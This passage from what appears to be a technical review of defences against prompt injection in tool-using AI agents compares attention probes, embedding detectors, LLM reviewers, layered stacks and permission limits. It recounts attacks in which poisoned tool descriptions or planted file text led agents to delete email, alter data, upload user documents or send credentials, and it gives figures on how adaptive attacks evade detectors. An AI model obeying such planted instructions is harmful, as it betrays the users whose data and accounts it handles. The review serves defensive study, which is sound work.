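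The attacks came from MCPTox, which has the same lead author as this work. The table shows results for the small open model Qwen3-8b, with reasoning off and on. With reasoning off, the model obeyed a poisoned description in 68 cases and ignored one in 744. Another 479 calls came from ToolACE, a collection of ordinary tool calls with no poisoned descriptions. With reasoning on, the model obeyed a poisoned description in 289 cases and ignored one in 606, and another 465 calls came from ToolACE.

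| Threshold | Obeyed attacks flagged (off / on) | Ignored attacks flagged (off / on) | Clean calls flagged (off / on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% / 98.6% | 38.9% / 30.0% | 7.5% / 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% / 95.1% | 13.1% / 7.1% | 1.5% / 1.9% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% / 91.9% | 3.9% / 1.2% | 0.4% / 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% / 87.4% | 0.9% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.4% |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced recall by about a tenth and removed nearly all the false alarms. MindGuard also distinguished attacks that the model followed from those it did not follow, although both put poisoned text in the context. The AUROC for this distinction ranged from 0.908 to 0.991 across seven combinations of model and reasoning mode.

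The false-positive rates at the highest threshold are based on very few errors. There were no false alarms in 479 calls, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. With reasoning on, there were two false alarms in 465 calls. At that false-alarm rate, if one call in 1,000 were hijacked, about 18% of flagged calls would be real attacks.

A high threshold is also more likely to miss subtle attacks. Wang and colleagues describe two that worked on Qwen3-8b with reasoning on. One made the model delete an email that the user wanted to mark as read, and the other altered a destination's longitude. Their ratios were 0.51 and 0.38, so thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 would miss both. A threshold of 0.3 would catch both but flag 8.2% of clean calls. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to keep attention low, but they report no test against one who tries.

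The ratio covers only tool descriptions, so it is not designed to trace a call back to an instruction on a web page. It would also miss the umbrella advertisement, which changes the agent's answer rather than a tool call. A genuine description that tells the model to use another tool first could raise the ratio just as an attack would.

### Detecting an injection and detecting its success

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* compared five internal signals on successful and failed attacks. It tested 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. An attack counted as successful if the model's response materially followed the planted instruction, which happened 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma. The study compared both successful and failed attacks with the same 1,000 harmless texts.

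- PIShield is a probe on the activations of the prompt's last token, trained to tell injected prompts from clean ones.
- J-Lens translates activations into words that the model is disposed to produce. A classifier then looks for concepts such as "injection" or "fraud".
- Attention Tracker measures how far selected parts of the attention mechanism, called heads, shift from the trusted task to the outside text.
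- The role signal measures how closely the model's internal representation of outside text resembles that of a system message.
- The exposure probe is trained to recognise when the latest tool output contains an injection. It comes from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*.

The table gives the AUROCs.

| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
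|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role signal | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-Lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones, by 0.20 on average, while the other three detected successful attacks better, by 0.17. This is probably because a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and therefore refuse, so it leaves a strong trace but does little harm. A subtler injection may leave a weaker trace of recognition but draw more attention as the model prepares its response.

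The training labels do not fully explain this split, because the exposure probe was trained to detect presence but still ranked successful attacks higher. Differences in wording may also contribute. The attacks that the study rewrote to make them succeed all contain a similar added directive, and they make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma but 7% of those on Qwen. Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was about 0.25 on both models, so the rewriting probably doesn't explain that advantage.

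A model can recognise an attack and still not resist it. Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and their probe had flagged it. According to figures cited in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, the model explicitly noted the risk but did not act defensively in 47.0% of those steps.

#### A separate probe for success

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, train one probe for presence and another for success. Both use the attention that the last token of the prompt gives to the rest of it. For each head, if $I$ is the attention on the developer's instructions and $D$ the attention on the outside data, the detector computes

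$$\rho = \frac{I}{I+D}$$

The presence probe is trained on clean and attacked prompts, while the success probe is trained only on attacked ones, labelled by whether the model followed the injected instruction. BASIS rejects a prompt only if both probes' scores exceed their thresholds. This lets the application finish its task when the model would have ignored the injection.

The presence probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models tested. However, every ordinary attack in the test demanded a fixed output and ended with the same sentence, so a search for that sentence would presumably have found them all.

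Whether an attack would succeed was harder to predict. Among attacked prompts, the presence score predicted success with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the success probe. On average, BASIS rejected 93.2% of the attacks that would have succeeded and 18.4% of those that would have failed. A detector based only on presence would have rejected nearly all of both. Translation was the hardest of the four tasks, and there BASIS rejected 30.7% of the attacks that would have failed.

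The tests also show that the planted text alone is not enough to predict whether an attack succeeds, because success also depends on the developer's instructions. When Qwen3-8B had to judge a text's sentiment, 265 of 500 attacks succeeded under one version of those instructions and none under the two most protective versions.

BASIS rejected fewer successful attacks when the attacker could see the probes' scores. The most effective of four adaptive attacks lowered the rejection rate from 94.0% to 73.3%, in a test with only 50 attacked prompts. None of the tasks involved tools, and each ended after one response. In an agent, an instruction that the model ignores at one step stays in the context and might still influence a later step, so a prediction about the next response alone can't establish that the text is safe.

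### No direct comparison with text embeddings

No published study appears to test a model's internal signals and text embeddings on the same tool descriptions or outputs. Wang and colleagues compared MindGuard with four other defences, including Attention Tracker and a prompted language model, but not with an embedding-based detector.

The closest comparisons are with text classifiers, which internal signals did not always outperform. On its own test data, TaskTracker had an AUROC of 0.996, against 0.988 for Microsoft's Prompt Shields and 0.974 for Meta's Prompt Guard. On a harder private dataset, which included tool use and long documents, it scored 0.934, below the 0.959 of a proprietary classifier trained on similar data. TaskTracker scored higher than that classifier, at 0.989, only after the researchers retrained it on similar data.

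Fomin found a larger advantage for activations. At a false-positive rate of 3.5%, his probe caught 68.2% of indirect injections, compared with 46.0% for a language model prompted to judge the text. ProtectAI's classifier caught 8% at a false-positive rate of 4.2%.

Some of the benefit may come from better training examples rather than access to the model. Kale and Vishwanath report that their added examples also improved a filter that reads only text. A fair comparison would train an embedding classifier and an activation probe on the same tool outputs, include a clean version of each injected output, and report successful and failed attacks separately. The embedding classifier might detect injections nearly as well, but it would be at a clear disadvantage in predicting whether they succeed, because that also depends on the agent's model and instructions.

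### Access, dependence on one model and delay

Internal signals are available only to someone who runs the model. Anthropic uses injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath, but a customer using an ordinary API usually can't read the model's activations or attention. The customer could run the text through a small open model and examine its signals instead, as Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest, but the small model's reaction may differ from what the agent will do. Monitors that check the agent's actions avoid this problem.

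A detector built for one model also doesn't transfer directly to another. Attention Tracker selected 19 heads on Qwen and 12 on Gemma, and Qin and colleagues trained separate probes for every combination of model and task. The best signal can differ between models too. Over all attacks, the exposure probe had the highest AUROC of the five signals on Qwen (0.836) and the lowest on Gemma (0.683). An operator who changes the agent's model would need to rebuild and retest such a detector, but could keep an embedding detector's embedding model, reference set and threshold.

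These detectors usually add little delay. A probe can reuse activations that the model computes anyway, and MindGuard added less than a second per call, under 5% of the total time, on one data-centre GPU. TaskTracker needs two passes through the model, but one covers only the user's request and neither generates text. Attention weights can be harder to obtain, because the fastest software for running models doesn't return all of them. All of these detectors require the model to read the suspicious text first, while an embedding detector can keep that text out of the context.

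## Why are embedding detectors combined with other defences?

An embedding detector uses only the text and stored examples. It does not account for whether someone approved an earlier version of a tool description, what the user asked for, or what damage the agent could do by obeying an injected instruction. Other defences use this information, so they can stop some attacks whose embeddings look normal. But every extra detector also flags some harmless text, and detectors that analyse the same text often miss the same attacks.

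### What each layer adds

| Layer | What it checks | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Exact wording and characters | Known attack phrases | Paraphrases |
| Hash or signature | Whether a description has changed | Any edit after approval | Descriptions that were malicious from the start, and all tool outputs |
| Embedding detector | Similarity to normal text or known attacks | Reworded known attacks, text out of place for the tool | Diluted attacks, attacks on the tool's usual topic |
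| Review by a language model | What the text asks for | Some harmlessly worded instructions | Attacks that also mislead the reviewing model |
| Permission and data-flow limits | What the agent tries to do | Actions outside the limits, however the attacker worded the text | Misuse of permitted actions, misleading answers |
| Human approval | A new description or a proposed action | Whatever the person recognises as wrong | Whatever people approve without reading |

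Pattern rules take little compute and work well on attacks that use familiar wording. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested the rules of the open-source detector prompt-shield on 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks not used to design it. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions and about 99% of attempts to extract data, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections without familiar keywords. An embedding detector may catch some of the rest if they are close in meaning to a stored attack.

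#### Hashes, signatures and approval on first use

Pinning can use a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits a single character, so it catches even small additions like the umbrella advertisement. A digital signature also shows that the description came from the holder of a particular key, so it protects against someone who tampers with the text in a registry, but not against a dishonest provider who signs a poisoned description.

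Pinning and signing don't cover tool outputs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check but still loads a poisoned project file into the model's context.

Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes a program that sits between the client and a server and combines pinning with human review. When a user adds a server, the program blocks all its tools and withholds their descriptions from the model until the user has read and approved the descriptions and the server's general instructions. If a tool's description or inputs later change, the program blocks that tool until the user approves the new version. If the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server until the user approves them.

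This only works if people read what they approve. Trail of Bits warns that users may stop paying attention when a server changes often, and suggests that organisations have security engineers review the changes centrally. The Extended Tool Definition Interface, a proposed revision of MCP, would use signatures to verify descriptions. It requires server and client developers to change their software and manage keys, while the Trail of Bits program works with existing software.

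#### Review by a language model

A language model can consider what an instruction would make the agent do, which an embedding represents poorly. Results from *BrowseSafe++* suggest that having a model review text can be useful even when the agent runs on the same model. Fifteen models received the same attacked web pages in two separate tests. In one, the model had to say whether the page contained an injection, and in the other it had to carry out a user's task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that page in the detection test.

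A separate review could therefore stop many injections that the agent would otherwise follow. The 74% figure probably overstates the benefit, because it includes models that flag almost everything. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, also flagged 69% of clean Markdown pages. Among stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of attacked pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5.

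False alarms are the main drawback of reviewing every output this way. Of the models given only a detection prompt, GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 score, but it flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. Its accuracy implies a recall of 96% to 97%. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% of clean pages, but its implied recall was 77% to 80%. Reviewing 1,000 pages cost $19 to $181 with the frontier models and about $0.18 with the researchers' own small detector, which they had fine-tuned on pages from the same benchmark. This difference is a good reason to run a cheap detector before a large model.

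### How much does a second detector help?

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, they both miss only 1%, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second detector adds nothing and 10% still get through. Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the two miss rates are $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the correlation between misses is $\rho$, the share of attacks that both detectors miss is

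$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

With two miss rates of 10%, this is $0.01 + 0.09\rho$. A correlation of 0.4 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 4.6%.

False alarms also depend on how the operator combines the detectors. The table assumes that each flags 2% of harmless text.

| When the system blocks a text | Attacks missed, independent errors | Attacks missed, identical errors | Harmless text blocked, independent errors | Harmless text blocked, identical errors |
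|---|---|---|---|---|
| If either detector flags it | 1% | 10% | 3.96% | 2% |
| Only if both flag it | 19% | 10% | 0.04% | 2% |

If either detector can block a text, adding a second detector improves recall but almost doubles the false alarms. Blocking only texts that both detectors flag almost eliminates false alarms but nearly doubles the misses.

### Why detectors miss the same attacks

Detectors that read the same text share some weaknesses. A long page can dilute an instruction for all of them, and none can check who wrote it. Developers also often train them on the same public collections of attacks, so their training data lacks the same new kinds of attack.

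*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks miss the same actions. The checks examined actions that an agent proposed, such as deleting a database, rather than tool text. Two language models each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but both missed 5.2% of the actions, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. A set of 174 pattern rules missed 13.4% on its own, but the rules and one of these models both missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent.

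The rules were a better addition than another language model. Yang took every combination of three models from a group of four and counted how many of the actions that all three missed were caught by the rules, and how many by the remaining model. Across the four combinations, the rules caught 86 and the remaining model caught 22. These counts treat a referral to a person as a miss. If a referral counts as a catch, the rules caught 31 and the remaining model caught 21. Using a model from a different company brought no clear advantage.

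Making one detector more accurate doesn't always improve the combined defence. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any three of the models had missed. A detector's own accuracy still matters, though. The original rules missed 53% on a set of actions they were not designed for. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the checks.

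Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model produce harmful content. They used two old models and attacked each defence separately. On the main model, Vicuna-7B, the correlations between the defences' failures were between 0.49 and 0.65, excluding pairs with a guard model that blocked almost everything. But two runs of the same attack on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62, so much of the overlap came from some harmful requests being easier to get answered than others. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the association, so two defences can fail together even if their designs have little in common.

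Neither test included an embedding-similarity detector. Such a detector probably shares fewer errors with pattern rules than with a text classifier trained on the same attacks, but this needs measuring. Changing the text that a detector receives can also reduce the overlap in errors. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-OSS 20B read each page as HTML, as Markdown and as an accessibility tree, the structured version that screen readers use. It caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single format, and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three counted as a detection. Combining the formats this way would have produced a false-positive rate of at least 35%, the highest rate for any single format.

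#### Attacks aimed at one detector or at the whole stack

An attack designed to evade one detector may still trigger another. Munirathinam adapted 20 attacks to evade a detector that looks for changes in writing style, and the detector's recall fell from 100% to zero. The full stack of defences caught all 20, or 14 with its trained classifier turned off. The stack's true recall could still be as low as 86% because the test used only 20 attacks, and those attacks targeted only one of its parts. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) reported that optimised tool descriptions still succeeded in 51% to 81% of cases against four stacked defences.

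### What a full stack costs

In *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025) tested three layers of defence against poisoned tool descriptions: signing, vetting by a second language model, and simple rules that block risky patterns. The agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.5. None of the layers was an embedding detector, but the results show how drawbacks add up when several layers can block.

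| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 41.2% | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| Signing | 47.0% | 8.2% | 91.8% |
| Rules | 51.5% | 12.9% | 87.1% |
| Language-model vetting | 63.6% | 18.8% | 81.2% |
| All three | 72.2% | 21.6% | 78.4% |

The last two columns add up to 100% in every row, so they reflect the same drawback. The full stack blocked 15 more of every 100 harmless calls than the agents did without it, and still let 28% of attacks through. Signing helped least, as expected when a description may be poisoned from the start.

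The layers seem to have caught largely different attacks. If each layer had independently blocked the same share of attacks as it did alone, the three together would have blocked 72.9% of the attacks that undefended agents let through, very close to the measured 72.2%. This fits Yang's finding that different mechanisms combine well. The stack was still weak because each layer missed many attacks.

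The false-positive rates are less certain. Another comparison in the same paper gives 28.2% for language-model vetting alone and 21.8% for the full stack, but a stack in which any layer can block should raise at least as many false alarms as any one of its layers.

Error rates measured for separate layers can also mispredict the error rate of the whole stack. On Vicuna-7B, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured seven defences separately and estimated a combined false-refusal rate of 60%, but the assembled stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts. Attacks also succeeded more often than the separate results predicted, by 10 percentage points for six of the layers. Layers run in sequence, and some change the text that later ones receive. An operator therefore needs to test the assembled stack on harmless text as well as on attacks.

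### When should an embedding detector block, escalate or only log?

For tool outputs, a sensible place for the embedding detector is after the pattern rules and before the more expensive review:

1. Before the agent starts, the operator limits which tools, data and internet addresses it can use.
2. When a server connects, the client compares every tool description with the approved version and holds back anything new or changed.
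3. When a tool returns an output, a program normalises the text and applies the pattern rules.
4. The embedding detector scores the text, in pieces if it is long.
5. A language model reviews any text that scores above the threshold, with the user's request for context.
6. The client quarantines text that the reviewing model considers malicious, and a person can release it.
7. Before any action that could do serious harm, a fixed policy or a person decides whether to allow it, even if no detector has raised an alarm.

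MCP-Guard and CASCADE use a similar order, and in CASCADE the stages after the rules helped mainly by clearing the rules' false alarms.

Operators so rarely have to approve new tool descriptions that a language model and a person can usually review each one, so an embedding detector is mainly useful for sorting a large backlog.

#### Escalating

Escalation suits a detector that has decent recall but raises too many false alarms to block outputs on its own. Suppose tools return 100,000 outputs, 100 of which contain attacks, and the embedding detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. It sends 90 attacks and 1,998 harmless outputs to the reviewing model. If that model has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the detector's, it flags 81 of the attacks and about 40 of the harmless outputs. Precision rises from 4.3% to 67%, and the reviewing model reads only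 about 2% of the outputs.

At GPT-6 Astra's false-positive rate of about 15% on web pages, the reviewing model would flag about 300 of the escalated harmless outputs instead of 40. If it reviewed all 100,000 outputs, it would flag about 15,000 harmless ones. These figures may be too optimistic, because the reviewing model may be more likely than average to flag harmless text that the embedding detector has already flagged.

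The disadvantage is that the reviewing model never receives the 10 attacks that the embedding detector misses. Escalation therefore needs a lower threshold than blocking does. If an agent can do serious harm, it may be better to review all the untrusted text it reads, whatever the embedding score.

#### Blocking

Automatic blocking makes sense if the detector rarely raises false alarms on the tool in question and the agent can manage without the blocked text. A weather tool with uniform outputs is a good candidate, but a web-search tool usually isn't. Text that almost exactly matches a stored attack is also a good candidate. Quarantine reduces the harm from mistakes. In the Trail of Bits program, the agent receives an error message in place of the flagged output and can retrieve the original once the user has marked it as safe.

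#### Logging

Logging is useful while an operator is learning what a tool normally returns and setting the threshold. It doesn't stop an attack, and attacks may be hard to find in the log later. Anthropic points out that if a poisoned output steers an agent into leaking data, the leak appears in the log only as a successful, authorised call. The company therefore prefers to inspect outputs before they enter the model's context, although this adds delay, and says that a small, fast model can do it. A detector that only logs, or that reports after the agent has read the text, as Zeph's does, should not be the only protection for an agent that can do serious harm.

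### Limiting what the agent can do

Permission limits work even if every detector misses the attack. Suppose a web page tells an agent to email private files to a stranger. If the agent can't read private files or send email, the instruction fails, however well the attacker disguised it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm that remains possible after security controls are applied.

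McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, explains that the risk of data theft is greatest when an agent can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination. An attacker needs all three abilities to steal data by planting text, so removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

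The most common limit is a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections available to the agent's programs. More precise systems also take the user's current request into account. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, describe one that works as follows:

1. The system creates a short-lived certificate of permitted actions from the user's message. Documents and tool outputs cannot add permissions.
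2. It hides tools that the request doesn't justify. If the user asks for a summary of this month's records, for example, the agent can read those records but has no export tool.
3. It checks each proposed call against the certificate, including which records the call would affect.
4. It applies the organisation's ordinary permissions as well, so a certificate can narrow the agent's authority but never extend it.

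In 306 trials with language models, the system let no unsafe action run to completion. It still accepted some unsafe proposals as drafts, at rates of 9% to 27%, without carrying them out. Stricter checks removed these drafts, but at a "substantial utility cost", according to Zhu and Wang. The trials used only 34 synthetic tasks, so they are limited evidence of how the system would handle real requests.

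Permission limits can also have gaps. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to run. Outside researchers showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The network control allowed the upload, as designed, because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed the problem by also checking that each request carried the user's own session credentials.

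Limits on actions also do little against attacks that only change what the agent tells the user. For example, an attacker can still make an agent recommend the wrong product even if the agent has no permission to buy anything.

#### Human approval

A person can approve risky actions one at a time, but frequent requests make careful checking unlikely. Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The approval rate alone isn't proof of carelessness, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. Adding a sandbox, where the agent could work without asking, reduced the number of requests by 84%.

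McKerchar recommends approving safe, frequent actions automatically and asking a person about rare and irreversible ones. The same reasoning applies to alerts from an embedding detector, because a reviewer will soon learn to dismiss them if most of them are false.

### Should permission limits be the main defence?

McKerchar argues that operators should assume attackers will sometimes control the model and concentrate on limiting the damage. Adaptive attackers have repeatedly beaten detectors, while a rule that denies access to a file works regardless of what the model has read. Even a model trained to resist attacks leaves some risk. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, a model it has since replaced, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt but 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

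In one of Anthropic's internal tests, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions that included sending secret credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the legitimate user, so a detector had nothing unusual to find, but limits on file and network access could have stopped the transfer.

The main objection to strict limits is that they make agents less useful. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, accepts this and mentions pilot projects that failed because the agents were too restricted to be worth using. An agent that can contact only listed addresses can't research freely on the web, and one that has only tools with fixed inputs can't improvise when a task needs something else.

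Some of the strongest designs are also little used. In CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, the model proposes actions and a fixed policy program outside the model decides whether to carry them out. McKerchar wrote in 2026 that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or similar designs. Simpler limits such as sandboxes are more common. Most agent software offers one, though users often have to turn it on. Anthropic runs code for its Claude chatbot in temporary containers on its own servers, offers a sandbox in Claude Code and runs Cowork's code in a virtual machine.

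The objection justifies keeping detectors, but not using them in place of limits. If an agent only looks up forecasts and has no access to private data, simple limits prevent most serious harm and an embedding detector adds little. An agent that must read strangers' emails, consult customer records and send replies couldn't do its job under strict limits. Detectors are most valuable for this kind of agent because the permissions it needs also allow harmful actions.
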